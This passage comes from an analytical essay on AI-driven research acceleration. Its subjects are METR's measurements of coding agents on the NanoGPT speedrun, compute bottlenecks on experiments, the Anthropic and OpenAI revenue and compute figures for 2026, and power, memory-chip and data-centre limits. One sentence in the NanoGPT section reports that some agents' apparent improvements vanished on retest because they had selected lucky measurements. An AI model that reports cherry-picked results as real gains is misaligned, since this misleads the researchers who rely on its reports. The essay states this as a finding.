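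Records of code are more objective, but it is harder to estimate research output from them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times the code is only four times the work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR do not accept the conclusion.

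All of these estimates imply that AI helps, but they differ in how much of METR's acceleration it would explain. A twofold gain in labour would explain only a small part, and a fourfold gain would explain most of it. The informal twelvefold figure would explain all of it but has the least published support.

### Agents working alone

AI development can become a self-reinforcing cycle that runs without people only if agents can improve training methods by themselves. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this ability by the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers experiments as well as the human's wages or the agent's tokens.

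METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two experienced contributors said that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and warned that the true figure could be very different. It then had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, which had a training time of about 86 seconds, and allowed high spending on six runs.

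The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again, so these agents had only selected lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. But even a $3,000 horizon means matching a person on an improvement of only about 1.2%. METR also judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

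METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. An agent quickly finds the kinds of improvement it is good at, and running it again doesn't double the gain because it has already found them. Human researchers start more slowly but can keep finding improvements. Gains from test-time compute plateau in research as they do elsewhere, and raising the agent's limit would require a better base model or better training.

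METR concludes that agents working alone would not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT. It did not test people working with agents, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use them, and newer models have since appeared. The result is therefore compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, but not with agents alone producing it by mid-year.

Evidence from inside AI companies also points to limits on what agents can do alone. In a survey that METR cites from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but that the agents still needed a lot of human guidance, especially on more complex tasks. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which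 ideas and results to pursue.

### Experiments need compute

In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its agents ran the experiments inefficiently, but the figure illustrates the main objection to the idea that AI research will speed itself up. An AI company can multiply its research labour by running more agents, but those agents compete for the chips they need to test their ideas.

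Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, so ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. If better methods multiply labour but not experiments, progress speeds up only when 0.55 × r is above 1, which raises the threshold for self-sustaining growth from an r of 1 to about 1.8. An r of 1.3 then has the same effect as an r of 0.7 in the table of three rounds, and progress slows down. If better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, the threshold returns to 1.

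Compute may also explain part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for research experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that counting this increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would contribute 55% of their combined effect, which would lower AI's share to 44% (55% of 80%). AI would still be partly responsible for the extra compute, since productive agents make it worth buying. But the compute would come from outside the software cycle, and the increases would not continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

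OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. When new security rules in August cut the compute for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that OpenAI's staff leave few chips idle.

A related objection is that many innovations improve efficiency only slightly in small experiments but greatly in large training runs. In an invented example from Davidson, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run with far more compute. If researchers discovered the design when runs were small but measured its value years later, when runs were 1,000 times larger, they would record a fourfold gain, although most of it came from the extra compute. An estimate of r based on that gain would be too high for a period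 in which AI does the research and compute hardly grows.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months rather than after a thousandfold increase in compute. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, the apparent gain from better methods is about 3.3 times. A fair comparison would use a model trained with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

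Frequent comparisons keep the error small for two reasons. First, compute grows less between comparisons. If it grows fivefold a year, it grows only by a factor of 1.5 in three months. Second, once both the old and new recipes include a method, any further increase in its value affects both and cancels out.

The remaining error can matter if r is close to 1. Because r compares growth rates, the correction in Davidson's example is the ratio of the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3, or about 0.76. It would reduce an estimated r of 1.3 to about 1.0, the threshold. The example shows that a modest correction could determine whether r exceeds the threshold, but its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence that the real r is too low.

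Davidson's reply also concerns how to measure past progress. Even with more agents, a company would still need large experiments to discover methods that work only at large scale. Small experiments can still produce useful methods, however. Muon, now a widely used method for updating a network's parameters during training, came from the NanoGPT contest, where a whole training run takes less than two minutes. Nobody outside the leading companies can say how common such cases are.

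Pachocki forecasts that AI-assisted research could bring a burst of advances in pre-training algorithms as early as 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September it announced that it had reached its earlier goal of a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Pachocki knows OpenAI's unpublished results, but he also leads the effort whose success he is predicting. If he is right, pre-training methods from 2027 should clearly beat those from 2026 in training runs of the same size. Davidson is asking AI companies to publish that comparison.

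## Revenue and the division of chips between training and serving

In the flywheel's revenue path, customers attracted by better models pay for the chips that train the next one. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its whole compute bill, while OpenAI's revenue covered about half of its costs. Both companies still needed investors to fund growth ahead of sales. Their share of the world's chips was also growing, and that growth can't continue much beyond 2030.

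### Customers' money and investors' money

On the strict reading, the loop includes only compute that customers pay for, since investors can stop funding compute even while the models improve. A useful measure is therefore how much compute a company could buy without investors' money.

According to Epoch AI, which used projections from December 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion that year and spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, a gross margin of 40%. The remaining $1.8 billion, before staff and other costs, would cover 44% of the $4.1 billion it spent on compute for training and research.

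The margin on serving limits how much training a company can fund from revenue. At a 40% margin, serving costs 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, so a company without investors can spend at most 40% of its compute budget on training and research, whereas Anthropic spent 60%.

The table shows how the balance changed in 2026. Anthropic's figures for that year come from its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). OpenAI's results for 2025 come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its compute spending comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter compute figure is one-fourth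 of the $50 billion that its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend in 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 151% | −5.2 (before depreciation) |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.7 |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 48% | +1.0 |
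| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 16 | 122% | −20.9 |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 | about 12.5 | 125% | −10.9 (adjusted) |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded its compute costs by $7 billion, so it covered the compute for both training and serving. Counting only compute costs, the margin on serving was at least 42%, the figure if all the compute went to serving. If serving still accounted for 40% of compute costs, as in 2025, the margin was about 77%. Anthropic had an operating loss, but it would have made a profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

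Anthropic's accounting makes its ratio of compute to revenue look somewhat better than it would under some other companies' accounting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) points out that Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces gross. It counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost, which raises revenue but not profit.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported that revenue had risen nearly 50% in a quarter. The Wall Street Journal, citing documents for investors, reported that the adjusted operating loss had grown from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

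The loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. But these ratios imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.25 of extra cost. Growth of that kind needs more money from investors every quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

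Anthropic has investors' money in reserve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. With no revenue, that would pay for almost four years of compute at the third quarter's rate, but only about 14 months if its compute bill kept growing fourfold a year.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are another outside source of money. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others pay for construction years before the rent covers the cost. Much of that money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* finds that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and now takes up most of their operating profits.

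### The apparent loop gain

Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Comparing this growth with revenue gives a rough estimate of the loop gain.

Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on compute. If doubling its compute doubles its revenue, it can afford to double its compute again, and the loop gain is 1. If doubling its compute raises revenue by only 41%, it can afford 41% more compute, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and the loop gain is 0.5.

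OpenAI's annualized compute spending and revenue both roughly tripled between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which would mean a loop gain of about 1. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualized compute spending grew about sixfold and its revenue 15-fold, for an apparent loop gain of 1.5.

Both numbers are almost certainly too high. Better training methods, which belong to the research path, also increased revenue. Anthropic won customers from OpenAI, which added nothing to the industry's total revenue. And many people were still learning to use models that already existed. You and Bye distinguish this diffusion from progress in the models, and expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent earlier, was about 900%. That could reflect better models, new habits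 or both.

### Serving against training

A chip can't serve customers and train the next model at the same time. Serving brings in money now, while training brings in more money later if the new model is good. Suppose that a company's useful output is proportional to its serving compute multiplied by its training compute. With 100 chips, an even split gives 50 × 50, or 2,500 units, and an 80–20 split in either direction gives only 1,600. A company that gives too many of its chips to serving therefore gains at first but loses out when its next model arrives late or weak.

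Experiments use some of the compute set aside for training and research, so only part of it goes into the next model. Epoch AI used the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to test whether companies that can learn from the leaders need fewer experiments and can put more compute into their final training runs. The results for MiniMax were consistent with that idea, but those for Z.ai were not. If a company gave 60% of its compute to training and research and used a fifth of that for the final run, only 12% of its total compute would go directly into the new model.

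Reinforcement learning makes the conflict between training and serving less rigid because most of its chips generate rollouts, which is nearly the same work as serving customers. A developer could move some chips to rollouts at night and back to customers in the morning. Pre-training is less flexible because it needs many closely connected chips for months. The lifetime-cost calculation also implies that a heavily used model should be smaller and train on more text, which would free chips.

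### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

So far the leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI measures that stock in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The world total in operation was 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the three companies used about 20% to 30% of it. With the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and social media recommendation and advertising systems, among other things.

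OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power. If theirs keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If all five leading developers grew that fast from a combined 45%, they would use every AI chip in the world in less than three years.

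Part of the laboratories' growth is therefore a one-time gain, like the early expansion of reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from chips moving from one laboratory to another, which does not increase the world's total compute. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's computing power, including an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

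Once this room is gone, the laboratories can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy.

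### The compute crunch

Customers may want more inference than the available chips can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that is roughly as capable as GPT-5. Blackwell chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate depends sharply on how much text the model has to read, as the table shows.

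| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Capacity (tokens written per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

Epoch AI estimated that demand could reach 0.2 to 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as it is used at Apple and Meta. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were as long as those that coding agents make.

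Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. If both rates continued for two years, demand would rise 100-fold and supply less than 12-fold. But the tenfold figure doesn't measure demand for a fixed model at a fixed price, because prices fell over the period and providers may have served many of the extra tokens with small models. The capacity figure for long requests may also be too low, since Epoch AI treats each request as new, whereas agents can reuse stored computation from earlier steps.

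Prices are better evidence that chips were scarce. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting compute used to fall about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A company that quadruples its spending gets 5.7 times as much compute if prices fall 30%, but only 3.1 times as much if they rise 30%. Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. In a shortage, each dollar of revenue therefore buys less compute for training, even if laboratories can charge more.

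Inference capacity has since grown faster than the crunch analysis assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Memory probably explains part of the difference. To write a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with the stored record of each user's text. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, but one read serves every user the chips are handling at that moment, while each user's record must be read separately. For 500 users, the records add about 140 gigabytes if each holds about 8,500 tokens, and about 2,100 gigabytes if each holds 128,000. With the longer records, the chips must read about four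 times as much data in total to write everyone's next token, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed for agents with long records.

According to Epoch AI's May analysis, total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data, was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold. Bandwidth's faster growth accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. The remaining factor of about 1.5 probably comes from better software and from 4-bit arithmetic, which isn't included in a count of 8-bit operations. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which can triple the speed of text generation.

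Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth in tokens processed, so a crunch is still possible, though the later finding implies it would be milder. The 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power is also slower than the threefold growth in Epoch AI's illustration. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their share for less than four years.

The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. Software development caused most of it, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. Evans expects models to become a low-margin commodity, which would be worse for the flywheel than a shortage. If the margin on serving fell to 20%, revenue from customers could fund at most one dollar of training for every four dollars of serving, however much they used the models. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's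 revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and OpenAI also cut prices. Anthropic's margin has so far held up despite this competition.

### How long spending can keep growing

Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that money will run out. The largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and about $25 billion in 2026, a 2.35-fold increase each year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

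Commenters on the essay thought the slowdown would be less severe. One pointed out that lower profit margins for Nvidia could cut the cost of data centres by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expected better chips and more chip production to give growth of about 1.56 times a year, which would reduce the 22 years to about 17.

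The $140 billion system looks affordable at 2026 revenue levels. Spread over four years, it would cost $35 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The $770 billion system would cost about $190 billion a year over the same period. To cover that, a company that spent 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did, and 60% of that compute budget on training would need revenue of about $550 billion a year, which would make it one of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic would reach that level by mid-2030 if its revenue grew 1.7-fold a year.

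That is much slower than its recent growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it 4.6-fold over a year. But it had risen 144% in the quarter before, and Blodget (2026) infers in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew from July to September. This is consistent with a report cited by You and Bye that annualised revenue had already reached $65 billion by the end of July, slightly below the average for the whole quarter.

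Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. A chip shortage could also have held sales back, since Anthropic was buying expensive compute at short notice during the same months. If so, sales should pick up as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, but that capacity will become a burden if the limit was demand.

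Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). That averages $105 billion a year, well above current revenue, and customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Yet the commitments are too small to sustain the present growth in compute spending through 2030, because if that spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend the $448 billion by about August 2028.

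In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The 2026 figures support this for the next year or two. After that, much depends on whether revenue keeps pace with compute spending. If Anthropic's revenue only doubled in a year while its compute spending quadrupled, that spending would rise from 58% of revenue to 116%, and investors would again have to pay for part of it.

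A funding limit would also take time to affect the models. One of Nesov's commenters expects laboratories to spend two or three years learning to make full use of the compute they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, slower progress would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

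## Power, chips and construction time

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for factories to make its chips and for data centers to be built and supplied with power. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that these physical limits would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Supplies have since grown fast enough to keep such a run possible. Memory chips are the scarcest input in late 2026, and they matter at least as much for inference as for training.

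### The 2024 forecast

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To reach it by 2030, developers would have to keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own.

| Constraint | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
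|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data estimate covers web text, images and video, but not text generated by AI models. Epoch AI expected power to become limiting first among the four constraints, followed by chips.

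The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and was released 28 months later, so growth was almost exactly fourfold a year. At that pace, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would follow in late 2029. But companies rarely disclose their training compute, and some of the best models of 2026 may have used more than Grok 4.

### Power

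One gigawatt (GW) is enough electricity for about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power needed for a 2030 training run starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

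On the supply side, Epoch AI assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run could draw about 8 GW. Varying these assumptions gives the range of 2 to 45 GW.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They expect the power demand of the largest runs to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The lower rate continues the past trend. The higher one follows if compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year but developers no longer lengthen runs by much, because they don't want to wait for a new model. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, energy efficiency improves by a third and runs get 15% longer, power grows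 4.5 ÷ (1.33 × 1.15), or 2.9-fold. They forecast only demand and did not examine in detail whether power companies could meet it.

Data-centre power has grown quickly since the 2024 study. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 GW, already within the study's range for a single campus in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach 5 GW in early 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a plan by the chip company Broadcom and two investment firms for more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is two-thirds of what the 2024 study allowed for all AI in the United States in 2030. But the first $35 billion of financing was for one gigawatt, so at that price the whole plan would cost over $700 billion.

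Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI calculated that building and fueling new gas power plants would add about 20% to the cost of H100 chips. By 2030 it might add 40%, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient, so a dollar's worth of chips will draw more power.

Delay is the bigger problem. In 2024, new US power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Builders can finish a large data centre in under two years, so a company that relies on new grid capacity may end up with a building it can't fully power.

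Companies can avoid the queue by buying power directly from a neighbouring plant, but this can cause disputes. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. Companies can also build gas or solar plants in under two years, though gas plants may need new pipelines, which can face political opposition. Bottlenecks in data-centre construction continued in late 2026, and *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) lists them among the fears that had pushed down AI-related shares.

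### Spreading a run across sites

A developer can also avoid a local power shortage by dividing a run among several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of training text, and the sites then combine their results into one update of the model's parameters. Epoch AI considered data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop and each update takes two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

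Bandwidth between the sites is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single fast network switch from 2024 would take about five seconds per update, limiting the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With 8 to 32 switches on each link and the improvements expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and spreading runs this way looks technically sound. But in June 2026, Epoch AI described clusters that join campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the scale of the largest runs. The size of a single site therefore still limits pre-training in practice.

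Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across data centers, because most of its chips only generate rollouts. These chips receive regular copies of the updated model and send back mostly text, so they don't have to be in the same building as the training chips.

### Chips and their components

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about five months on about 20 million H100 equivalents, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory could get at most a fifth of the world's production, so the world would need to produce about 100 million.

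At the present growth rate, total chip sales would easily pass that number. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach 100 million in late 2027 and almost 800 million at the end of 2029. The 20 million chips for the run would then be about 2.5% of the total, the same share of installed capacity that a leading run used in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the total would only just reach about 100 million by the end of 2029.

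Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, were growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents because the newer chips are also more powerful.

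An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Advanced packaging joins the two, mostly using CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. These companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and PC makers, but they had to wait for new production lines to get much more memory or packaging.

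Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, well above the 60% annual growth it had planned. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Each chip also needs more memory than before. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

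The memory manufacturer SK Hynix predicts a longer shortage. In July 2026 its chief executive forecast that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By October the company was warning that the shortage could last through 2030, and long-term contracts already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix stands to gain from these warnings, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. But large customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, which suggests that they believe the warnings.

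*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the other two inputs, packaging and TSMC's most advanced logic, were also in short supply in September. Logic is likely to become scarcer as Rubin and other AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, including a newly announced 3-nanometre factory due to start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*).

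A factory started during a shortage opens years later, when demand may have fallen, so manufacturers have a reason not to build as fast as they can. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk of overcapacity for memory, and manufacturers' caution may prolong the shortage.

### Construction and lead times

The largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this maximum doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, although errors in the data mean the true rate could be from about 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Computing power per site has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

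The size of the largest site has since levelled off. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest in late 2026, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend, with a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. If capacity kept doubling every seven months from there, by mid-2029 one site would have the 20 million H100 equivalents needed for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run.

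In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors can't be sure what a much larger investment will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the returns on each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because an AI company has to build things it could previously rent or buy.

| Laboratory's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
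|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase took 3.9 years and the one after it 4.9, growth would fall to 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's own extrapolation, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2035 instead of about 2030. Training runs could still grow quickly for another year or two, because a laboratory can give them a larger share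 of its chips.

Lead times can be shorter than the table suggests. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. The expected date for Hyperion is now about two years earlier than in 2025, when it was late 2029 or 2030. TSMC's new 3-nanometre factory should start production less than two years after its announcement, although it is in an area where TSMC already has factories. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large as its best guess.

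By late 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in spending. OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. One likely reason is that companies no longer wait to see the returns on one investment before committing to the next. Anthropic's long-term commitments and SK Hynix's contracts for 2027 and 2028 reserve supply years ahead. This avoids the delay, but a company that overestimates demand will have to pay for capacity it doesn't need. Construction of a site due to open in 2029 usually has to start by 2027, before anyone knows how well the models of 2028 will sell.

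### Why more chips can't always shorten a run

More chips can process more training text at once, but the model's updates have to happen in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a critical batch size, extra text improves each update very little. Within an update, the calculation passes through the network's layers in order and then back again, and each of these steps takes a minimum time however many chips share the work.

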